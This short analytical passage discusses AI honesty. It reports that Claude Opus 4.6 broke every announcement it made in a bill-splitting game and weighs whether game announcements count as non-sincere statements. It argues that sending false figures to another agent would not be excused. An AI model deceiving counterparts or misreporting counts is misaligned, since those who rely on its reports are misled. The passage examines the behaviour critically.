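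Writing a rule down does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement it made in the first round of the bill-splitting game, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's standard. The constitution exempts statements that both sides understand are not sincere, such as lines in a role-play, and one could argue that announcements in a game are similar. That argument would not excuse an agent sending Monday figures for Alder, because Birch would expect a true count.
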